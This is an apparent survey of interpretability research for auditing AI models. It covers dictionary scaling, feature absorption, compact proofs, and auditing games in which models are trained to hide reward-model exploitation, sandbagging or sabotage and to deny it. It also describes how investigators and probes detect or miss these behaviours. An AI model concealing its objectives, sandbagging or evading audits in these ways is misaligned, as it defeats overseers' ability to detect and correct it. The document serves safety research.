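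It also moved predictably with the size of the dictionary. Let *N* be the number of live entries, meaning those that were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept had an even chance of getting its own entry when its frequency *f* was slightly below 1/*N*. As a rule of thumb,

*N* ≈ 1/*f*

The SAE with 34 million entries had only about 12 million live ones, so its threshold was around one appearance in every 12 million tokens.

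### How large a dictionary would have to be

Suppose an auditor wants an entry for an obscure toxin that appears once in every billion tokens. Under the rule, the dictionary needs about a billion live entries, or about 2.9 billion in total if 65% of all entries are dead, as in the largest SAE.

The cost grows faster than the dictionary. If an SAE has to see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to *N*. Compute is proportional to the number of entries times the amount of text, so it grows with *N*². A dictionary 83 times larger than the largest one therefore takes about 6,900 times the compute:

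| The concept appears once in | Live entries needed | Total entries, if 65% are dead | Compute relative to the 34-million SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million tokens | 12 million | 34 million | 1 |
| 100 million tokens | 100 million | 290 million | 70 |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion | 2.9 billion | 6,900 |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 billion | 29 billion | 690,000 |

Only the first row describes an SAE trained in this study, and the other rows are extrapolations that depend on the rule continuing to hold. It is also uncertain how many of the "dead" entries are really dead, since some may be working features for very rare concepts. An entry that is active on average once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of being inactive throughout a sample of 10 million.

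These sizes still give only a 50% chance of catching the toxin, which is far too low to support a claim that nothing is missing. If an auditor cared about 100 dangerous concepts and each had a 99% chance of getting an entry, the chance that all 100 had one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, assuming the misses are independent.

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet has. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet did, and they called this untenable. They hoped for more efficient algorithms, such as SAEs that need fewer examples to learn a rare feature.

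Finding particular concepts may take less compute. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's, so the experiment could not show whether a concept's frequency matters in the SAEs' text or in Sonnet's. If it matters in the SAEs' text, an auditor could add thousands of documents about toxins to that text and get the entry from a much smaller dictionary. But this works only for dangers the auditor already has in mind.

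A dictionary can also capture information that has no entry of its own. The researchers point out that entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Such combinations make gaps in the dictionary less serious for someone who wants to read the model's activations. But they are a problem for enumeration, because a model could represent a dangerous idea through several entries that each look harmless.

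### Why a longer list may not be a more finished one

The smallest SAE had one entry that responded to San Francisco, the SAE with 4 million entries had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. This is called feature splitting, and Bricken and colleagues had already seen it in their one-layer model. Bereska and Gavves define a feature as a unit that can't be decomposed any further. The original San Francisco entry doesn't meet that definition, because it split into eleven in a larger SAE, and there is no sign yet of a size at which splitting stops.

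An auditor who approves an entry therefore hasn't settled whether its parts are safe. A broad entry for dishonesty might be active mostly on fiction and news reports. A larger dictionary might split off a narrow entry for misleading the model's developers, which the auditor would have wanted to examine separately. Templeton and colleagues mention the related risk that conclusions could depend on how an SAE happens to group such concepts.

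Olah's essay notes that features often seem to form families that vary along a few dimensions, such as "word X in language Y". An auditor could then check a family as a whole, much as one can understand a large database without reading every record, and further splitting within the family would do little harm. But larger dictionaries also contain new concepts. The two larger SAEs for Sonnet had a group of earthquake entries near the San Francisco ones, and the smallest SAE had nothing corresponding to them. An auditor can't tell from a count of entries how much of a dictionary's growth is splitting and how much is new concepts.

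Feature absorption is harder to notice. It can happen when a specific feature always occurs with a more general one. Suppose a model has features for deception and for faking test results, at right angles to each other and each with strength 1. Whenever the model represents faked results, it also represents deception. A correct dictionary has one entry for each feature, and both entries are active on text about faked results.

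Training can do better on its own objective by changing the direction of the "faked results" entry so that it points along both features at once, and keeping the "deception" entry inactive whenever the "faked results" entry is active. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the number of active entries on text about faked test results falls from two to one, and the sparsity penalty that Templeton and colleagues used falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. The "deception" entry now responds to every kind of deception except faked test results, but someone describing it from the passages that activate it would probably just write "deception".

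When a more specific entry absorbs some cases of deception, someone who monitors the general "deception" entry will miss them, even though the dictionary reconstructs them perfectly and the specific entry covers them. Absorption therefore undermines the premise that researchers can understand each entry. Enlarging the dictionary may make this worse, since each new specific entry can absorb more cases from a general one.

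A list of features can cover a model only if everything the model represents consists of such features. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes the more basic objection that this strong hypothesis is probably false, though weaker versions are probably true, and that listing features may therefore be a poor strategy. The error floor in dictionary scaling is compatible with this view but does not prove it.

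### Whether danger has a recognizable feature

*Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* says that naming features after their strongest activations gives "a false sense of security". It points out that the feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge is active mostly on text unrelated to the bridge, so its name would be a poor reason for an auditor to consider it harmless.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested the premise about recognizable features more directly. It used a game that led 38 models to lie systematically, and examined the SAE entries of two models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Entries that an automatic labeler had associated with deception failed the paper's activation and steering tests. However, the overall pattern of activity across many unlabeled entries did help detect whether a model was complying with the rules in an insider trading scenario.

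A case from Claude 3 Sonnet is more encouraging. The model falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, and researchers found that a feature for internal conflict was active. When they strengthened it, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it can't forget things. Strengthening a feature for openness and honesty also worked. Both features were recognizable, but the researchers said they might not have predicted the one for internal conflict. A search limited to features labeled "deception" could have missed it.

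Some features may not correspond to any human concept. Bereska and Gavves cite adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that are too small for a person to notice but still fool a network. On one interpretation, the network is responding to real patterns in the data that mean nothing to people. Bereska and Gavves expect that features may become more abstract and less intuitive as models surpass human abilities, so the models that most need checking would have the feature lists that are hardest for people to read.

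### From the list to every situation

Some evidence suggests that what researchers learn about a feature from ordinary text also holds in other settings. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, yet many of the features also responded to images of the same things. The feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to general discussion of them and to flawed code. If this holds widely, an SAE trained on discussions of a danger might also detect the danger when it occurs, though the researchers call these observations very preliminary.

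The connections between features are a bigger obstacle. Because features in superposition overlap, the weights can appear to connect two features that have no useful relationship. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) names these misleading connections interference weights and describes them as a central issue for moving from single examples to the model as a whole. Anthropic studied attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid them. Enumerative safety can't avoid them this way, because an auditor who promises that a deception feature never affects a certain kind of answer has to know which of the feature's many apparent connections can matter on prompts that nobody has tried.

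### Nanda's argument about deceptive AI

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that neither interpretability nor black-box methods will provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough. Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to such safeguards. He accepts that internal computation would be harder for a deceptive model to fake than outputs, but thinks people hold black-box methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either.

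The main difficulty is proving that a model has no dangerous mechanism. If researchers don't find a mechanism for deception, they may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule one out. Models also seem to have a long tail of messy special-case rules besides their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the clean part, but isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to make its computations harder to read.

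This is mostly an objection to the last step of the enumerative argument, because a list with unknown gaps can't support a claim about every situation. Nanda is not very confident in the forecast, and makes an exception for a world with huge numbers of AI researchers, who might, for example, inspect every SAE entry in detail.

One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid having to prove a negative by running only that part and leaving out the rest, where any hidden deception would be. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts they cover. Nanda added that the exact strengths of SAE entries could carry unnoticed information, so researchers might not understand a part they had labeled. The compute-equivalent losses from splicing in SAEs also suggest that, for now, a model stripped down this way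 would be much less capable than the original.

Another commenter thought the standard was too high. They expected future models to tend either to hide their goals and pass them on to their successors, or to help people align those successors. Interpretability would then need to show only whether the level of deception is high and rising or low and falling, which doesn't require a complete list of features. That would be much easier, but only if there are just two tendencies and researchers can measure the level of deception without being fooled.

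Nanda concludes that partial detection is still worth having. Suppose black-box tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an internal check misses 50%. If the misses are independent, both methods miss only 5%, so even a mediocre internal check halves the risk. If the internal check catches only models that the other tests already catch, the figure stays at 10%. The benefit therefore depends on how often the methods fail on different models, which laboratories could estimate from models with known problems. Olah's essay raises the worry that if AI systems do the interpretability work, precautions against an untrustworthy AI auditor might make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

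In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda called "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI" incredibly helpful. In his summary, Wiblin suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, combined with other methods, would help people muddle through. He also reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

### Proofs built from explanations

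The strictest form of the goal is a mathematical proof about a model's behavior on all inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed how an explanation of how a model works can make such a proof shorter. The paper's models read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer, one attention head, activations of 32 numbers and about 8,300 weights.

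A computer can check all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. This proves the model's exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the model works, and each additional number in the input would multiply the number of cases by 64. The researchers found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to. Since the order of the numbers hardly matters, a proof can replace the full set of inputs with a much smaller set of simple ones that have at most three different numbers.

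The proof also has to deal with whatever the explanation leaves out. Circuit studies often replace the rest of the model with average values, but a proof must assume that the unexplained parts do the most harm they possibly could. The resulting guarantees, averaged over 151 trained models, were:

| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
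| Use the model's division into separate paths, and check simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the proof further | 2 million | 70.2% |

The explanation cut the work by a factor of about 4 million while lowering the guarantee by fewer than five percentage points. The shortest proofs gave much weaker guarantees, because the explanation did not match the model exactly and the worst-case assumptions added up. With cruder ways of bounding the unexplained parts, some guarantees fell to a useless 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding of small, patternless errors as a key challenge.

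*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a general test of explanations, since a more accurate explanation gives a stronger guarantee and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. The test is unusually hard to game because vague labels don't help prove anything. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since extended the method to models trained on modular addition and related operations from group theory. The method is hard to scale to larger models because people have written the proofs by hand. The paper explores deriving them with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, but how to turn the crosscoder's results into a formal proof remains to be worked out.

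AI systems might take over writing the proofs, but errors would still compound, and this could easily become worse in a model with a hundred layers. A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has defined "never deceives the user" as exactly as "outputs the largest number".

### What would count as progress

A good way to measure progress on enumeration is to check how large a dictionary must be to find concepts of a given rarity. A new method would be a real advance if it reliably found concepts that appear once in a billion tokens with far fewer than a billion live dictionary entries, or with a small fraction of the compute used to train the model. Testers should choose the concepts before the dictionary is built, drawing them at random from the model's knowledge, including rare ones.

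Researchers would also need an estimate of how many features a model has, which Templeton and colleagues did not have. As the list nears completion, larger dictionaries should mostly split existing entries and add few new concepts, absorption should become rarer, and separate training runs should produce nearly the same list. For proofs, the natural next step is to guarantee performance well above chance for a small language model with several layers, even on one narrow task.

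Probably no major group still has listing every feature as its primary aim. Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer pursues complete understanding of models (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*), and Anthropic's team had moved much of its effort elsewhere by December 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, recommends treating interpretability as one of several layers of defense, not as a guarantee of safety on its own. Researchers are still working on parts of the problem, including compact proofs and decomposing whole sets of weights, and either could revive the larger goal if it scaled.

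## Finding problems that were planted in a model

Nobody can list a model's features completely enough to rule out danger, so laboratories have also tried an easier test of their tools. They plant a problem in a model and see whether investigators can find it without being told what it is. The organizers know the right answer, which is rare in interpretability research. Investigators often succeed, but black-box methods have performed best in the two broadest comparisons so far. The clearest gain from looking inside a model came from a tool that describes activations in English, though much of its output is made up.

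### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, a red team trains a hidden objective or habit into a model, and usually trains the model further to deny it. The red team then checks that the model behaves as intended and doesn't readily reveal the objective or habit. Investigators, often called the blue team, receive the model, a set of tools and a deadline. A referee then compares their findings with what the red team planted.

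The result means little unless readers know which tools the investigators had. Investigators may have only a chat window, or they may also be able to write the start of the model's reply and let it continue. White-box access lets them read and change the model's activations. Some games also let them search the training data, which may contain the answer in plain English. If a team with all of these tools wins, the organizers still have to repeat the game without white-box access to learn how much it contributed.

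### The hidden objective that three teams found

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. The audited model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden objective was to get high scores from its reward model, a second network that rates a language model's answers during training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the red team planted the problem. The team wrote documents about an invented University of Oxford study of 52 errors that all reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The target model learned about the study from these documents during pretraining. Further training taught it to act on 47 of the 52 errors while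 hiding that it did so. Investigators had to find the single motive behind the model's dozens of odd habits.

Three of the four teams that played found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a larger benchmark of the same kind. This is weaker evidence for interpretability than it would otherwise be, because the training text for the SAE in the original game included the planted documents, which is an unusual advantage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task relied crucially on access to training data, and they are concerned that such an SAE may work mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

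Investigators could also uncover the hidden objective without reading any activations. The model had learned to conceal its objective when it spoke as the assistant, but it revealed more in other roles. Samples revealed something about reward-model errors 1.2% of the time when researchers had the model write the *user's* next message, and 11.4% of the time when they had it continue a third-person description of the assistant. At the higher rate, 20 samples would contain at least one revealing passage about 91% of the time, though an investigator would still have to recognize it among the others.

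Whether these tricks work depends on how well the red team trained the model to keep its secret. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the target from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and the tricks almost never worked on the finished version. But an ordinary SAE that had not been trained on the planted documents contained a feature that was active whenever the model acted on one of the supposed errors. The feature responded to needless decimal places, unprompted movie recommendations and reminders to vote, as well as to the planted documents.

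An auditor would want to find this kind of common cause. But in the original Llama model, the feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual label would not have suggested a hidden motive. The researchers already knew the objective when they found the feature, and they did not run a game to test whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't know the objective.

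### AI agents as investigators

A person can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that researchers can rerun from scratch as often as they like. It questions the target model, searches the training data, uses interpretability tools and tests its guesses. It solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It often failed because it settled on an early guess and stopped looking for alternatives.

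Anthropic then ran many of these agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The gain of 29 percentage points came from using more compute, and the agents could see no more of the model than before. Any comparison between tools therefore has to hold the number of attempts constant.

Both rates are for agents that had interpretability tools and could search the training data, and Anthropic calls the tools and the search key to winning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained on text that left them out. A laboratory could train an SAE on its model's real training data, but harmful documents might be extremely rare there, and some problems may not come from any particular documents.

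Anthropic tested two other agents. One builds tests for a behavior that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read, and the score doesn't account for that work.

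### AuditBench and the gain from white-box tools

A single target model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models. They chose 14 behaviors, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations and with documents describing the behavior. They then used two methods to train each version not to confess, and the method that explicitly penalized confessions worked better.

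The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. After a fixed amount of work, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behavior. It investigated every target 16 times with each set of tools, so each overall rate below is based on 896 investigations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
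| Writing the user's next message, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the investigator began, with the helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The benchmark included five white-box tools: two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens (which shows what words an activation in the middle of the model already favors), and an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations). These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest quarter of the targets, the models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They changed the rate by less than one point on models that had learned from conversations and had the same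 weaker training. On the two groups with stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points.

Each group has 14 models, so the four changes can be averaged directly, and their average is within half a point of zero. Steering toward honesty, which a laboratory could stop using, lowers this average. The best white-box tools, activation oracles and a different kind of steering, each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors. But even on the easiest models, the best black-box tool did far better, at 86.6%.

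A case that favors SAEs shows the same problem. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, whose features for AI governance led the investigator to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised the number of successful runs to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. An SAE paper could truthfully report an eightfold improvement, but an auditor with access to the black-box tools would have had little reason to use the SAE.

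The investigator was also bad at using good evidence, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried it. On the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE found directly relevant features for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering toward honesty misled the investigator, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and it spent its time on those.

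These failures make a poor score for a white-box tool hard to interpret. The information may be absent from the activations, or a better investigator might have used it. The black-box techniques also gave no benefit until researchers added a helper model that ran them on many prompts, so white-box tools might improve with similar work. However, Sheshadri and colleagues had already added several rounds of filtering to their SAE and activation oracle tools. They still say the choice of such support matters as much as the underlying technique.

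### Extracting secret knowledge

Winning an auditing game also takes a good strategy, so researchers can test the tools more directly by giving their output to an auditor that guesses immediately. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues did this with three kinds of model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One gave hints about a secret word, one followed an instruction hidden in an encoded string, and one adapted its advice to the user's gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller language model that saw a transcript with or without extra information from a tool.

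When the auditor asked about the secret directly, writing the start of the target's reply or having the target write the user's message revealed the encoded instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. (Random guessing would get the gender right half the time.) The logit lens and SAEs helped more than the transcript alone, but less than these black-box techniques. Hardly any technique revealed the secret word, although the black-box techniques worked better when researchers asked for it in another language.

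Cywiński and colleagues think white-box tools did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret. If it doesn't represent the word "gold" while refusing, the tools may have nothing to find in its activations. The tools did better on ordinary questions, where the model needed the secret to give a good answer. An auditor therefore has to get a model to use hidden knowledge before reading its activations, but may not know which prompts will do that without knowing what the knowledge is.

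As a control, the researchers ran the same white-box tools on the original models, before anyone had planted a secret. In nearly every setting, the output gave no benefit or misled the auditor. The gain therefore came from the planted knowledge and not from extra text that happened to prompt a good guess. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

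### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are a more recent white-box tool. An NLA describes an activation in a passage of English rather than with an SAE's dictionary entries. It consists of two copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a word in its input and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to reproduce the activation. Researchers train the two together, rewarding descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error.

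Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model. After this step the FVU is about 0.6 to 0.7, and further training lowers it to between 0.2 and 0.4.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on the reward-model game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. The NLA was trained on generic text without the planted documents, and in the hardest version the investigator could not search the training data. The paper reports that investigators with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for those without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the investigator got the target model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read NLA descriptions that called this a known reward-model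 bias.

This is the strongest evidence so far that reading activations can reveal a concealed motive that other methods miss. SAEs trained on the same generic text did not help, because they had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Investigators with an NLA still failed in about six of seven runs. When they could search only the pretraining documents, they found the invented Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing.

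The result also depended on choices that an auditor facing an unknown problem could not make so easily. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Text from NLAs at a later layer often mentioned particular habits but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the older rules had undervalued. That was reasonable, and they checked the grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand, but the change could help only investigators with white-box tools.

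An NLA doesn't identify mechanisms either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbalizer itself as a black box, since nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given statement. The NLA's success supports the idea that activations contain information worth reading, but gives much less support to the more specific view that researchers should break a model down into features and circuits.

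### Whether the words are true

The main objection to NLAs is that they make things up. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared each claim in the descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released with the text the model had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA for Qwen produced "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

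The descriptions were still informative. A judge that saw only the description answered questions about properties of the source text, such as topic, tense and sentiment, with 79% to 86% accuracy. A claim with no support in the text can also be true of the model, because the model may represent something, such as a suspicion, that the text doesn't state. Auditors care most about these claims, but can't check them by rereading the transcript.

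*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the training objective causes such errors. A description earns a reward if it lets the reconstructor pick out the right activation, even if it describes that activation incorrectly. "Tracy Ellzell" is the wrong name, but it may indicate to the reconstructor that the text is about an unusual personal name, which would be enough to earn a reward.

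True information can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues show that, for activations of length 1, the lowest average error a reconstructor can reach is

error = 2 − 2‖**μ**‖

where **μ** is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, which point up, down, left and right. With no description they average to zero, and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half of them, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2. The description "up or right" rules out half of them as well, and it lowers the error to about 0.59. Both descriptions are equally informative, but training rewards only one of them. Lek and colleagues propose a different reward that also takes account of how the possible activations are spread out. In their tests it kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the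 growth of invented claims.

It is unclear whether ordinary NLA training makes invention worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial but stayed roughly constant over training, while Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that invention rose as reconstruction improved. Either way, the reconstruction score does not measure whether an NLA's claims are true, although *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes it as the main criterion NLA users apply.

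Auditors can reduce the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated over several neighboring tokens were more reliable. They also edited descriptions and steered the model using the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited versions. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-finished couplet changed the rhyme to match in about half of the attempts. This supports the description, but an auditor would have to run such a test for each important claim.

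In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried rewarding natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for claims that a judge could verify. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the claims considerably more accurate, but doing it for longer made the descriptions vague. They also built tests that resemble auditing tasks. For almost every way of phrasing the question, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was better at guessing a writer's age, historical period or native language from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. It therefore had information that it could not report when asked. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an NLA has less to add.

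Every score in those tests improved during the first 100 steps of training. After that, some got worse even though the reconstruction error kept falling. On one test, which involved determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, neither longer training nor a better NLA helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several white-box tools, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior.

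NLAs also take a lot of compute. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. An auditor therefore has to choose which tokens to examine, and may miss the ones that would reveal the problem.

### Whether planted problems resemble natural ones

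Red teams usually plant a behavior with brief training on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, so the problem may be easier to find than one that developed gradually over months of varied training. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an early draft. Their white-box tools did unrealistically well at finding the secret word because the narrow training had biased the model's activations toward it everywhere. When they mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data, the advantage disappeared.

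Planted problems can also be harder to find than accidental ones, because a red team that wants to win will train the model specifically to defeat the investigators. The red team can train in a behavior that needs no written reasoning, whereas a model that schemes on its own might write out its plans where a monitor could read them. We don't know whether planted problems are easier or harder to find overall. A tool that works on many models with different kinds of training is therefore more convincing than one that scores well on only one kind, and by that standard the white-box results in AuditBench are weak.

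Published games also become less reliable as tests over time. Anthropic developed its first investigator on the same game it used for the final test, and acknowledges that the score may be unrepresentative. An AI investigator's training data may also contain descriptions of the game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it lacked information about the paper by Marks and colleagues.

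### False alarms on clean models

In most of these games, investigators know that a problem was planted, so they can keep looking until they find it and have no reason to conclude that the model is fine. In AuditBench, the investigator always submits ten guesses, so it would submit ten wrong guesses about a clean model. Someone auditing a real model has to decide *whether* there is a problem, and a high success rate in a game doesn't guarantee that an investigator can do that well.

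*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell sandbagging models, which hide an ability during a test, from clean ones. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared two sandbagging models and three clean ones, and gave the clean ones harmless quirks that might look suspicious. To win, the blue team of auditors had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each clean model, with evidence that a referee could follow.

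After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompting and probes, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly judged all three clean models to be sandbagging. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. The probes were more useful than the black-box methods because they pointed to deception in one of the sandbaggers, but they also raised false alarms on clean models, and the team could not tell which readings to trust. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. The most useful method was to train a model briefly on correct answers and see whether its score jumped, which requires access to the weights but no understanding of them.

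A behavioral audit at Anthropic did much better on an easier task. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work without training them to hide it, and added two clean models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who read a selection of them classified all five models correctly within two hours, without needing to examine activations. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averages over thousands of transcripts hid those that revealed sabotage.

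The two games differ too much for their methods to be compared, and with only five models each, neither gives a reliable error rate. But the results of both include mistakes on clean models and the hours people spent. Without those figures, the sandbagging game's result would have looked much better, because a team that flags four out of five models will catch most of the bad ones.

### What a convincing audit score would report

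A lab that wants to show that interpretability improves its audits should report four numbers. The detection rate is the share of models with a planted problem that the audit flags for the right reason, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. The third number is the cost of staff time and compute, including the compute used to train tools such as SAEs and NLAs. The fourth is the gain over black-box methods, which means little unless both kinds of audit have the same budget and false alarm rate.

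The following figures are invented for illustration. A laboratory tests its audits on 100 models with planted problems and 100 clean ones. The last column assumes that 1 in 20 of the models it will audit in practice has such a problem.

| Audit | Hours per model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of flagged models that have a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 20 | 60% | 5% | 39% |
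| Black-box | 50 | 68% | 5% | 42% |
| Black-box and white-box | 50 | 78% | 15% | 21% |
| Black-box and white-box, stricter threshold | 50 | 72% | 5% | 43% |

With the same hours and the same false alarm rate, white-box tools raise detection by 4 points. The difference between the first and third rows is 18 points, but 8 of those come from spending more hours and another 6 from flagging models more readily.

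The last column shows why the threshold matters. If 100 of 2,000 models had a problem, the audit in the third row would flag 78 of them along with 285 clean models, so nearly four in five of its warnings would be wrong. With the stricter threshold, it would catch six fewer bad models but flag only 95 clean ones.

A gain of 4 points is also too small to measure with 100 planted models. If each kind of audit had its own set of models, the standard error of the difference would be

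√(0.72 × 0.28 / 100 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 100) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. Bringing the standard error down to 2 points would take about 1,050 planted models for each audit. Running both audits on the *same* models would reduce this number, because differences in difficulty between models would largely cancel out. It would also reveal which problems only the white-box audit had found. Four extra detections might justify the cost if they were all well-hidden motives that no amount of further questioning would have revealed.

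No published test yet reports all of this. AuditBench has the widest range of targets and a fair comparison between tools, while the sandbagging game has the strictest rules on false alarms. AI investigators make it practical to combine these strengths by adding clean models to a large benchmark and letting the investigator answer that it found nothing. If white-box tools then raised detection on the hardest targets, with the same resources and no more false alarms, that would be better evidence for the interpretability program than any reconstruction score. If they repeatedly failed this test even with capable investigators, it would be hard to justify funding them for auditing.

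## Contests with simpler methods

Auditing games take many hours to run, and the result depends on the investigator as well as the tool. Researchers have also tested SAEs on smaller tasks that need no investigator, such as detecting a concept in a text, making a model write about it, or removing what the model knows about it. Simpler methods already exist for these tasks and have usually outperformed SAEs. SAEs have done better at finding things that nobody had thought to look for, although a simple method matched them in one such comparison.

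### Why a good decomposition should win

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described another way to test whether their work on SAEs was making progress, since they had no list of a model's true features to check SAEs against. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with goals as hard as detecting deception, they should already make some easier task possible, or achievable with fewer resources. The task had to make sense to someone who had never heard of interpretability, and the competing methods had to be well built.

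The team chose probing because it expected SAE probes to do better than ordinary probes on text unlike the training data, even if they lost on text that resembled it. An ordinary probe puts a weight on each of the thousands of numbers in an activation, which gives it many ways to fit coincidences in its training data. A probe that uses only a few SAE entries has far fewer. If those entries match concepts that the model uses, such as danger or violence, the probe should keep working on unfamiliar text.

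### Detecting harmful requests

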